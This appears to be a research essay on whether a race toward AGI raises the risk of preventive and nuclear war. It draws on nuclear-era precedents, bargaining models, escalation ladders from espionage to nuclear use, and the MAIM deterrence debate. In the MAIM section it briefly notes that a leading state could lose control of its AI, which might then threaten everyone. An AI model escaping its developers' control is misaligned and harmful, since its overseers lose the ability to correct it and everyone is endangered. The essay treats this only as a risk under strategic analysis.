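If Kennedy's guess of a one-in-three chance of war was right, the risk in 1962 was far above the 7% limit in the worked example. An attacker in the example would accept a one-in-three risk only if its loss from nuclear war were less than about 10.5, instead of the 50 assumed. Leaders may therefore care more about a strategic threat than the example assumes. They may also drift into a risk they would never have chosen at the outset, which a model with a single decision can't represent.

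The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that leaders will run nuclear risks over a change in the balance of power, but weaker evidence that they would attack over a change they couldn't see. The missiles in Cuba were recognisable weapons that American aircraft had photographed, whereas a data centre running a dangerous AI looks much like any other. The United States also began with a naval blockade, which left time for a deal.

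Rendall and colleagues also doubt that the race has begun. China doesn't appear, at least in public, to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but they warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. They also think a race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

### How sure leaders would have to be

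In the worked example, the declining state knows what will happen to it, but a real government would have to guess. Suppose it thinks its chance of winning later will fall to zero with probability w and otherwise stay at 0.5. War is then better than waiting only if the harm from war is less than 4.5w − 0.5. If the attack's other harms still total 0.5, the government shouldn't attack unless w is above 22%, even if there is no danger of nuclear war.

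*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) lists three things that America's adversaries might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use one to destroy their independence. The case for attacking depends on all three being true. If a rival thinks the first is 60% likely, and each of the others is 60% likely given those before it, the combined probability is just under 22% and an attack isn't worthwhile. At 80% each, the combined probability is 51% and the rival would accept a nuclear risk of up to 2.6%.

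Estimates vary widely on whether a country that alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney thinks the chance is more than 50%. A reader who had also studied the question replied that it was under 10%, because reliably disabling a nuclear power's second strike is so difficult. IAPS also expects that overcoming nuclear deterrence would be hard even with superintelligence, partly because states can isolate their nuclear command systems from outside networks.

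Fearon pointed out that a declining state wouldn't lose bargaining power if it could commit to fighting later instead of giving in. Nuclear weapons come close to providing that commitment, because a state that can't win a war can still threaten to ruin its enemy. As long as its second strike is safe, it may keep a good deal of bargaining power however far behind it falls in AI. The case for attacking early is therefore strongest if leaders expect AI to take away their state's second strike.

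AI-driven economic growth alone would probably be too slow to create the same pressure. According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), large and rapid economic shifts in power are exceedingly rare. AI might be an exception, but someone who expects a preventive war has to explain why AI would take effect so much faster than earlier technologies did.

The decision to attack depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. A RAND study discussed by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430* found that preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring a decisive advantage. Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how powerful AI might become could help leaders prepare but could also give them a reason to attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* notes that uncertainty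 might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

### Whether a rival would believe a promise of restraint

A government could avoid a preventive war if its rivals believed that it would not exploit its lead. Patell and Guest give two reasons why rivals might not believe this. The first is that the government would have to keep its promise after it had become far more powerful, when penalties that would deter it today, such as a fine or a damaged reputation, may be trivial. A government that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would therefore make the same promises as a peaceful one and break them when it was ready.

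The second is that governments change. Even if China trusted the current American leaders, it might not trust their successors, or it might expect the same leaders to become more aggressive once they held overwhelming power.

Fearon's example of two gunslingers shows how reputation can fail to prevent an attack. Both would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings doesn't restrain them, because a dead man can't retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage could put states in the same position.

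But even a partly convincing promise can work if it makes waiting more attractive than war. In the worked example, suppose a decisive advantage is certain but the declining state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will leave it with half of the future. The highest nuclear risk it would accept falls from 7% to 2.5%. If it put that chance above about 78%, it wouldn't attack at all. Patell and Guest add that a promise might need to last only until the weaker state catches up. They think proving restraint would be hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. They also suggest several ways to make a promise more credible.

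### Whether an attack would work

The declining state also needs a reasonable chance of success. If it expects to be helpless later and its chance of winning now is p, war is worthwhile only if its expected losses are less than 10p − 1. At p = 0.5 the limit is 4, as before. At p = 0.2 the limit is 1, and the highest acceptable nuclear risk drops from 7% to 1%. With non-nuclear losses of 0.5, an attack with less than a 15% chance of success isn't worthwhile.

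A limited attack has to do enough damage to remove the rival's lead without causing a war that destroys the attacker. These aims conflict, since sabotage large enough to remove the lead may look like the start of a general war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think the threat of sabotage could nonetheless deter bids for AI dominance, the idea behind MAIM. The attacker also has to act at the right time. IAPS expects that a takeoff lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, but an unexpected breakthrough might not.

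A state that already has AGI can face the same commitment problem. If it expects rivals to catch up, it expects its relative power to decline, and it may want to stop them while it can. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war unlikely overall, but think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's. If they are right, the risk of preventive war is greater after the first AGI exists than before.

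## What states did when rivals neared nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for a technology that leaders expected to be decisive. Since 1941, governments have repeatedly debated whether to attack rivals that were nearing the bomb. Their choices are a rough test of whether fear of a future shift in power leads to war, and whether the danger peaks around the time the technology arrives.

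The first such race took place during the Second World War, when Allied leaders feared that Germany would get the bomb first and attacked the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which made heavy water for the German programme. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes a failed commando raid in 1942, a bombing in 1943 that set production back by a few months, and the sinking in 1944 of a ferry carrying heavy water to Germany. Allied leaders were badly wrong about their rival's lead, since Germany was far from having a bomb. Because the two sides were already at war, we can't use these attacks to judge whether a race starts a war.

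### The American monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its leaders knew the monopoly would end. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study released by the US Defense Department, names Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill among those who saw a case for war with the Soviet Union while the monopoly lasted. The historian Gentile found that the idea was widespread in the United States and influenced military planning, but leaders were often cryptic about it because attacking first went against an American ideal. In a speech in August 1950, the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, favoured starting a war to secure peace, and the administration disowned his remarks.

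The historian Marc Trachtenberg, who examined the period from 1949 to 1954 in *A "Wasting Asset"*, thinks the Cold War impulse toward preventive war was stronger than the official denials suggest. According to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on his work, he argues that it was also much stronger than many scholars believe.

The United States held back partly because its nuclear monopoly was less useful than it looked. In May 1949 a military committee concluded that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first bomb that August. By early 1950 Paul Nitze, who was drafting the strategy paper NSC-68, thought the prospect of war was "considerably greater" than in the previous autumn, according to *America's Cold Warrior*. NSC-68 nonetheless rejected preventive war, partly because bombing alone would not make Moscow surrender and partly because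 many Americans would find such a war repugnant.

US interest in a first strike outlasted its nuclear monopoly. The American Prospect (1994) describes a secret 1961 meeting at which President Kennedy heard a briefing on a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. The United States did not yet have enough missiles for such an attack, but it probably would by December 1963. Kennedy asked how long citizens would have to stay in shelters afterwards and told those present not to reveal even the subject of the meeting. His question about shelters does not mean he had decided to attack.

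### China, 1963–64

Kennedy took the Chinese nuclear programme more seriously than almost any other foreign problem. One adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified files to show that his administration did much more than discuss the problem.

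In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent civilian officials a list of ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban, including sabotage, a blockade, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear weapon. In his covering memo, General Curtis LeMay called overt force unrealistic, because China might sign under pressure and then break the agreement. In this case the commitment problem was a reason not to attack. The chiefs also feared retaliation and escalation, and thought Soviet cooperation might determine whether the result was a wider war or a quick Chinese surrender.

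In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the Chinese nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested and predicted that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained". American officials then discussed a commando raid with Taiwan. Kennedy doubted that aircraft could carry 300 to 500 men as far as the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down, and he didn't want another Bay of Pigs. In December the Joint Chiefs of Staff completed a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack instead.

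Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear program in two studies. In 1963, he concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. American weapons could reach China but Chinese weapons could not reach the United States, so China's leaders would have to remain cautious. In April 1964, he found that an attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years. American intelligence might not have found every target, and China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

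On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. They left open bombing China's nuclear sites if war broke out for some other reason, and Johnson agreed the same day. He was weeks away from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. A last approach to the Soviet ambassador failed, and China tested its bomb on 16 October.

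The test exposed a serious intelligence failure. CIA analysts had assumed that China would use plutonium from a suspected reactor at Baotou, and in August they predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou that the analysts believed was behind schedule. A raid on the suspected reactor would have missed the plant that made the bomb's fuel.

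Leaders' beliefs about the effects of a Chinese bomb were central to the decision whether to attack. Kennedy expected a disaster and looked for ways to attack. Robert Komer of the National Security Council staff read Robert Johnson's first study and concluded that if China was going to stay cautious, the United States had less reason to act. Kennedy never saw that study, and Burr and Richelson think nobody can know what he would have done. American restraint in 1964 is therefore weak evidence about how a government would behave if it believed a rival's AGI would leave it helpless.

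### The Soviet threat of 1969

The Soviet Union had dismissed American worries about China, but it soon had its own. In September 1964, a month before the Chinese test, Khrushchev warned that he would defend the Soviet border with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation". In August 1969, with Soviet and Chinese troops fighting along the border, Moscow threatened action against China's nuclear forces. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to carry out the threat, while Fuhrmann says it seriously considered a strike. Tensions eased after the two countries' premiers met in Beijing that September.

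The Soviet Union threatened China in 1969 even though China already had nuclear weapons. But China's arsenal was still small, so the Soviet Union could have hoped to destroy much of it. The crisis also grew out of a border dispute rather than a sudden advance in Chinese technology.

### Iraq, Syria and Iran

Israel has been more willing to attack. In 1981 its air force destroyed Osiraq, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that was under international safeguards. Iranian jets had slightly damaged it the year before. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that without the raid Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and Israel would have been lost. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, but Iraq pursued the bomb with more determination and was close to building one when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

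In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Bush thought the mission would be easy but that attacking a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor before it began operating, and few leaders objected. As in Iraq, Israel had to destroy only one main facility.

Iran was a harder target. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, judged an attack less likely than media coverage suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war, Iran had spread its programme over many sites, and it had the expertise to rebuild quickly. The first reason weakened in 2024, when the two countries fired missiles at each other. Israel and then the United States attacked in June 2025. American aircraft dropped 14 huge earth-penetrating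 bombs, but the Union of Concerned Scientists cites reports of a US intelligence assessment that this may have delayed an Iranian bomb by only a few months. According to Perry World House, American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and make Iran negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by late 2026.

Fuhrmann and Kreps misjudged how likely an attack was, but they were largely right that it would achieve little. In the bargaining model, a state should not attack if it is unlikely to succeed. In practice, a government may attack anyway because it is willing to settle for a short delay in its rival's nuclear program, or because it convinces itself that it can attack again later.

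### What the statistics add

In peacetime, governments have considered more attacks than they have carried out. Fuhrmann describes several that never took place:

| Period | Who considered attacking | Target | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | Egypt | Israel's Dimona reactor | Israel attacked Egypt first |
| 1970s | Soviet Union | A South African nuclear plant | Moscow asked for American help and didn't get it |
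| 1982–87 | India | Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta | Indira Gandhi approved a raid, but India called it off |
| 1994 | United States | North Korean nuclear sites | The two countries reached a deal |

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) compiled a dataset of every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. In statistical tests, they found three conditions that made this more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the country seeking the bomb, and opposed foreign policy interests. In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same result for violent conflict, a coefficient of 2.845 that is nearly three times its standard error. This confirms the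 calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

The attacks on Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 are new cases, and both fit the same conditions. If those conditions also applied to attacks on AI projects, an American attack on China would be more likely than the reverse. The two countries fought each other in Korea and have opposed interests today, but only China is an autocracy.

The 2010 study found that neither the prospect of retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter states. Yet Fuhrmann himself writes that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because of the military costs, and that India held back partly because it feared condemnation. The discrepancy may arise because the study counts serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks. High costs could stop a government from carrying out an attack even if they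 did not stop it from planning one.

Sobek, Foster and Robison come closest to testing whether a state's risk of being attacked peaks before it gets nuclear weapons. In a statistical study of nuclear programmes and military conflict, they found that this risk rises as a state gets closer to the bomb, especially in territorial disputes. The risk drops sharply once the state has the bomb, though not below that of states that never sought one.

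This is the best historical support for the claim that risk peaks early, but it concerns ordinary military attacks, very few of which could have become nuclear wars. The drop makes sense because a bomb lets its owner retaliate. It is much less clear whether a first AGI would protect its owner in the same way.

### Whether the danger peaked early

The worst confrontations between the superpowers came early in the nuclear age. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948, the Korean War began in 1950, a second Berlin crisis began in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis followed in 1962. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban crisis. In the early years neither side knew how far the other would go, and both had reason to worry about how well their forces would survive a surprise attack. By the late 1960s each had missiles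 on submarines and in hardened silos, and the two governments had a direct communications link.

Even so, of the four possible paths for the hazard rate, these crises look like a peak after arrival, when both sides had the weapons but hadn't yet learned to manage the danger. The Cuban missile crisis came 17 years after the first atomic bomb and 13 years after the first Soviet test. It counts as a peak before arrival only if arrival means the point when both sides had secure forces. An equivalent peak for AI would come some years after the first AGI.

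The later period was calmer, but regional wars and false alarms remained dangerous even though both superpowers had secure forces that could retaliate. In October 1973 the United States put its forces on worldwide alert because it feared that Soviet troops would intervene in the Arab–Israeli war. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported an American missile launch, and weeks later some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise was cover for a real attack.

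The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is little evidence of when the danger was greatest. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the world would have had a 44% chance of getting through the 81 years since Nagasaki, and the chance would have been the same if half of that total hazard had fallen in October 1962. Historians can also study only the world that survived. If the Cuban crisis had led to nuclear war, surviving historians would probably judge Kennedy's decisions reckless rather than prudent.

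### From reactors to AI projects

In peacetime, states have bombed nuclear programmes only in countries without nuclear weapons, but both leading AI powers are nuclear-armed. The two clearest debates about attacking a nuclear-armed rival concerned the Soviet Union in the 1950s and China in 1969, and neither led to an attack. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a direct attack between the AI powers is less likely than the record of Israeli raids implies.

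The attackers also tended to be ahead of their targets. The United States was trying to keep its lead over China, and Israel its lead over its neighbours. In the usual AGI scenario, the state that is behind attacks the leader, and Egypt's plans in 1967 are closer to that. The nuclear record therefore fits better with Burdette and Demelash's expectation that a state would use force to keep an AGI monopoly than with the idea that the runner-up would attack in desperation.

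A rival's progress in AI is harder to judge than its progress towards a bomb. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Perry World House and RAND's collection, write that nuclear technology is a narrow field with visible infrastructure, while military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. In August 1964 American satellites photographed a test tower in the Chinese desert, and the CIA still got the date of the test wrong. An AI project may have nothing so visible to photograph. A government might therefore not know that it had a reason to attack, or might act on a false alarm. Sarah Kreps, who helped compile the data on nuclear strikes, expects such ambiguity to be the main danger before AGI.

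Destroying an AI project would probably be harder too. Osiraq was a single building that took years to construct, whereas a developer can keep copies of a trained model in several countries. Bombing its data centres might only slow the training of the next model.

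## Attacks on AI projects and how they could turn nuclear

A government that wanted to stop a rival's AGI would probably attack the AI project itself, and it might start with an attack the rival wouldn't notice. Nuclear war would follow only after several rounds of retaliation, if at all. The risk of nuclear war therefore depends on how likely an attack is and how likely it is to escalate. Strategists have written far more about the attack than about the escalation.

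### From espionage to nuclear use

Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how such a conflict might escalate. Spies first learn what the rival is building. Saboteurs then interfere with its training runs, so that the finished model performs worse than its developers hoped. If that isn't enough, the attacker moves on to open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then to physical attacks on them, and finally to wider hostilities that threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't mention nuclear weapons in this example, and they think even physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

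Oscar Delaney's analysis for IAPS adds the assassination of leading AI researchers to the steps China might take, and ends with two kinds of nuclear use. China might fire tactical nuclear weapons at American AI infrastructure, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States, creating an electromagnetic pulse that would wreck electronics across the continent. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to take the later steps than the earlier ones.

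The exchange could end at any step or move on to the next:

| Step | Why it might stop there | How it might go further |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Governments expect rivals to spy on them and rarely answer with force | The spies' reports convince their government that it is about to lose |
| Covert sabotage | The target blames ordinary faults, or can't prove who did it | The project recovers, or the target blames the wrong state |
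| Open cyberattack | Both sides treat it as a warning and negotiate | It cuts off power or services that have nothing to do with AI |
| Strikes on data centres | The attacker stops once the project is out of action, and the target limits its reply | People die on the target's soil, and both sides put nuclear forces on alert |
| Limited nuclear use | Both governments recoil from general war | Neither can be sure that the other's next weapon will spare its cities or missiles |

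Most known cyber operations fall near the top of this table. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that they have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses. AI is likely to change all three, though not equally, so past cyberattacks may be a poor guide to what a state with advanced AI could do. The limited effects of past attacks also help explain why they haven't started wars. Minor damage gives a rival little reason to escalate, but it won't stop the rival's AI project either, so the attacker may then try something stronger.

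Iran set a precedent for attacking data centres in wartime when it struck Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States. Iran has no nuclear weapons and the facilities were outside the United States, so a Chinese missile strike on a data centre in the United States would be far more dangerous. As Delaney notes, nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other. A long-range missile heading for a data centre would also look much like the start of a nuclear attack, and American commanders would have about half an hour to decide whether it was one.

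A conflict could also go straight from a cyberattack to a nuclear response. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. This threat may deter China from attacking. If China attacked anyway, perhaps because it thought a cyberattack was a moderate choice, the US government would have to either carry out its threat or show that it had been bluffing.

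Delaney sees some safety in the number of steps that would come before an all-out war. China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would show the United States how seriously it took the matter and leave time for a settlement. But this works only if China has time. If its leaders believed that an American project was weeks from success, they would have a reason to start with whatever attack was most likely to stop it.

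### MAIM as a prediction

Hendrycks and colleagues present Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) partly as a policy, but they also claim it already describes the position of the AI superpowers. In their view, any state that openly tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it finishes.

Their reasoning starts from the idea that superintelligence could speed up all military invention. They distinguish two levels of advantage it might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most conflicts, for example by destroying their critical infrastructure with cyberweapons, but it would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could defeat their nuclear deterrent as well.

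A state might get there by fully automating AI research. Suppose it runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, the state would complete a decade of AI development in a year. A rival that started a few months behind could be years behind by the end of that year.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the rival is in danger whether or not the project goes well. The leading state could lose control of its AI, which may then threaten everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. In the bargaining model, a declining state attacks because it can't trust the rising one. The possibility of an accident adds another reason to attack, which would remain even if the declining state fully believed a promise of restraint, because the rising state could still lose control of its AI unintentionally.

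They also think the rival would have the means to act. No state can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and the rival could sabotage the site during construction or threaten other targets. Governments that understand this should give up on sole control, and the stalemate would delay superintelligence.

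If governments heed the threat of sabotage, their rivals will seldom have to carry it out. Hendrycks and colleagues are much more pessimistic about what happens if a government ignores it. They consider the possible results of an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence and conclude that the typical one is extreme escalation. In one example, the United States pulls ahead of China and keeps control of its AI, but develops neither superintelligence nor a new superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but China condemns the attempt as a severe escalation. The United States would therefore run much of the risk of a confrontation even if its project failed.

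An important difference from mutual assured destruction is that under MAIM a state can bring retaliation on itself by building and training AI on its own territory, whereas under nuclear deterrence it does so by attacking. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls the idea "a sort of hyperactive Mutually Assured Destruction" with a relentless danger of preemptive action.

### What Delaney's 25% measures

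Delaney breaks the prediction into three premises about the United States as leader and China as challenger, and gives each a probability.

The first premise, at 70%, is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States develops superintelligence alone. Delaney takes such a loss to mean that the Communist Party would fall or that China would stop being a great power. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely, and American companies probably can't keep its spies out. But influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence, so China could fail to foresee the consequences of American progress even with excellent intelligence on it.

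The next estimate is a 60% chance that China acts on this fear and that its attacks delay American AI development by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust the United States to respect its sovereignty once China could no longer resist. But it might fear retaliation, or expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models. It would also have trouble deciding when to act, since progress towards superintelligence might have no obvious threshold.

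The last premise, also at 60%, is that the United States backs down rather than risk a third world war. Delaney thinks the American public would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and that China might accept limits on its own AI in return. But hawks could portray a deal as weakness, or Washington could decide that China was bluffing. China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

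Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The same figures also give the chances of the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects to, but doesn't delay American AI by six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay, and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
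| China causes the delay, and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The 25% is therefore the chance that MAIM slows American AI development by at least six months, not the chance of a nuclear war. In the cases the 25% covers, the United States ends the confrontation by making a concession.

The 17% is more worrying, but most of it need not lead to war either, because the United States could repair the damage, move its training to protected sites and carry on. The 28% also carries some danger, because an attack that delayed American AI by only two months could still provoke retaliation.

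Delaney gives no probability that the conflict turns nuclear, and the risk added by sabotage depends heavily on that probability. If the chance of nuclear war is 5% when the United States refuses to back down and 1% when it concedes, sabotage adds about 1.1 percentage points to the risk of nuclear war. If the chances are 20% and 5%, it adds about 4.6 points. A baseline risk of 0.5% a year comes to about 4% over an eight-year approach period, so sabotage would raise that risk by roughly a quarter on the lower figures and more than double it on the higher ones.

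Delaney's own probabilities matter less. If the chance that the United States backs down were 50% instead of 60%, the lower result would rise only from 1.1 to 1.3 points. To find out how dangerous an AI race is, researchers would need better evidence about how conflicts between nuclear powers escalate after the first attack.

### How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states will behave as MAIM predicts, because AI lacks most of the features that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming, knows who launched it, and will have enough weapons left to make retaliation devastating. Nuclear weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this in advance. Some of these points build on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025),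 a RAND commentary on the MAIM proposal.

Perhaps the most serious difference is the lack of an unmistakable event. A state could move towards superintelligence in many small steps, none alarming enough to justify an attack. In comments on the essay, defenders of MAIM replied that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a clear enough line. They argued that crossing it would take months, giving rivals time to notice and interfere, and that governments could clarify other lines through talks.

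This reply helps only if outsiders can tell when research has become fully automated. That may be hard, because AI already does part of the work and its share can grow gradually. Delaney agrees that the line is fuzzy but thinks it can still deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia is still more cautious than it would be if NATO never responded.

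Enforcing an unclear line is still dangerous, because a state that doesn't know it has crossed the line will see the attack as unprovoked and may retaliate more harshly. The drone comparison also involves a single aircraft, whereas a data centre may be central to a country's economy and armed forces. Delaney warns that a rival could see an attack on a data centre as more escalatory than the attacker intended.

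Sabotage is also much less certain to work than nuclear retaliation. A developer might rebuild its data centres, spread training across many sites or move it underground. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a state can't credibly threaten sabotage unless it is confident the sabotage would work, and that the target could make such threats even less credible by promising severe retaliation. China might then prefer possible domination to probable war. Defenders of sabotage as a deterrent answer that leading AI projects still need enormous computing power in a few places, so rivals can cripple them, but they accept that future projects may be less centralised.

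Wildeford and Delaney also question whether anyone will get far enough ahead to provoke an attack. They estimated in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States, and thought China could very likely steal a model. MAIM's defenders agree that the gap in capabilities is what matters. But they point out that a six-month lead could become a very large gap if AI research sped up, and they count theft as a form of sabotage because it removes the leader's advantage. By that definition, MAIM could operate for years without anything the public would recognise as an attack.

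MAIM also requires governments to see some training runs as close to acts of war. They now treat training an AI as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an outrage. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one influential paper will change these attitudes, though Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

These objections could support opposite conclusions about nuclear war. If threats of sabotage aren't credible, China may never attack, which would remove this route to war. If China does attack, unclear red lines and unreliable sabotage make the exchange harder to stop, because the United States may not understand what provoked the attack and China may need several attempts. The objections are strongest as a case against relying on MAIM for stability, but they don't establish that the approach period is more dangerous than it would be if MAIM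 worked.

### Attacks to preserve a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash look at preventive attack more broadly, including attacks by the leading state. Their study, published by RAND as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, identifies four variables that affect the decision, which Clark quotes:

- the characteristics of the shift in power that leaders expect
- how well different preventive measures would work
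- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

The expected shift in power depends partly on how quickly AGI spreads. If AGI reaches the economy and the armed forces slowly, a lagging state can hope to catch up. It has more reason to attack if it expects rapid change that gives its rival a lasting advantage.

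A government would also need to believe that it could use force without starting a general war. Burdette and Demelash think leaders might gamble on an attack if they expected AGI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction, and thought the attack could prevent this without starting a war that would destroy them anyway. A leader who expects a strike on a data centre to end in nuclear war has no reason to order it. Nuclear war by this route would therefore usually begin with a leader misjudging how the other side would respond.

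Burdette and Demelash applied their variables to three scenarios for preventive war and found that war is improbable, but more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one.

The four variables suggest some reasons for this. Before AGI exists, a lagging government has to guess how powerful it will be. A state that already has AGI can see what it does, and so knows better what it would lose if a rival caught up. It might also use AGI to plan its sabotage and strengthen its defences, so that it would risk less by attacking and be more likely to succeed. Its leaders might persuade themselves that disabling a weaker rival's project was a police action rather than an act of war.

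A state with a monopoly on AGI would also have reasons to hold back. It would already be ahead and might be able to stay there without fighting. Its rival would still have nuclear weapons, and being first to build AGI would not guarantee protection from them. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence. A government could therefore have a monopoly on AGI for some time without being any safer from a nuclear attack.

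Even if the total chance of an attack is only modestly higher after the first AGI than before it, the yearly risk could be much higher, because a monopoly on AGI might be short. Suppose there is a 2% chance of an attack in the eight years before the first AGI and a 3% chance during a two-year monopoly afterward. The risk then rises from about 0.25% a year to about 1.5% a year. But if the monopoly lasted only a few months, its holder might not have time to decide on and prepare an attack.

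A peak just after the first AGI could still come before transformative AI. The approach period ends only when some state has AGI in wide use, and the effects on the economy and on power could take longer still. If a company built AGI in its laboratory and its government attacked a rival three months later, the attack would come after AGI but probably before transformative AI. Burdette and Demelash's finding therefore counts against the idea that risk falls as soon as AGI exists, but not necessarily against a peak before transformative AI.

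RAND's paper on preventive action also covers the periods before and after AGI emerges. It examines how American and Chinese leaders would respond if their rival seemed about to win the race, and how they would respond if they won and then faced a challenge to their new dominance. Drawing on earlier shifts in power and the spread of nuclear weapons, it warns that both periods could be dangerous.

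CNAS divides the same transition into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is on the verge of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or nobody can observe its arrival. A state might then have a monopoly on AGI without knowing it, or attack to protect a monopoly it had already lost.

### Whether leaders would order an attack

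*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by Burdette and several co-authors, concludes that dystopian visions overstate the danger of AI causing a war and that decisions to start wars are "fundamentally about politics, not technology". World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?* quotes the article and grants that this may be true, but responds that any risk above zero is a cause for alarm. That is a fair point about nuclear war, where a small probability can justify a lot of effort, but it gives no reason to expect the risk to peak.

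Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from how wars work. Armed forces adapt to their opponents, which limits the chance that even a perfect intelligence could win easily. AGI on the battlefield would also face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories between great powers rare. If policymakers agree, they should see little need for a preventive war over AGI.

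The last condition matters because leaders could wrongly expect AGI to bring easy victories. The argument also applies better to the battlefield than to slower changes in economic power or a sudden threat to nuclear forces.

Simulated crises suggest that such beliefs would affect what advisers recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise in which participants advised the US president. They first learned that China had launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support because it had passed a threshold that it claimed was AGI.

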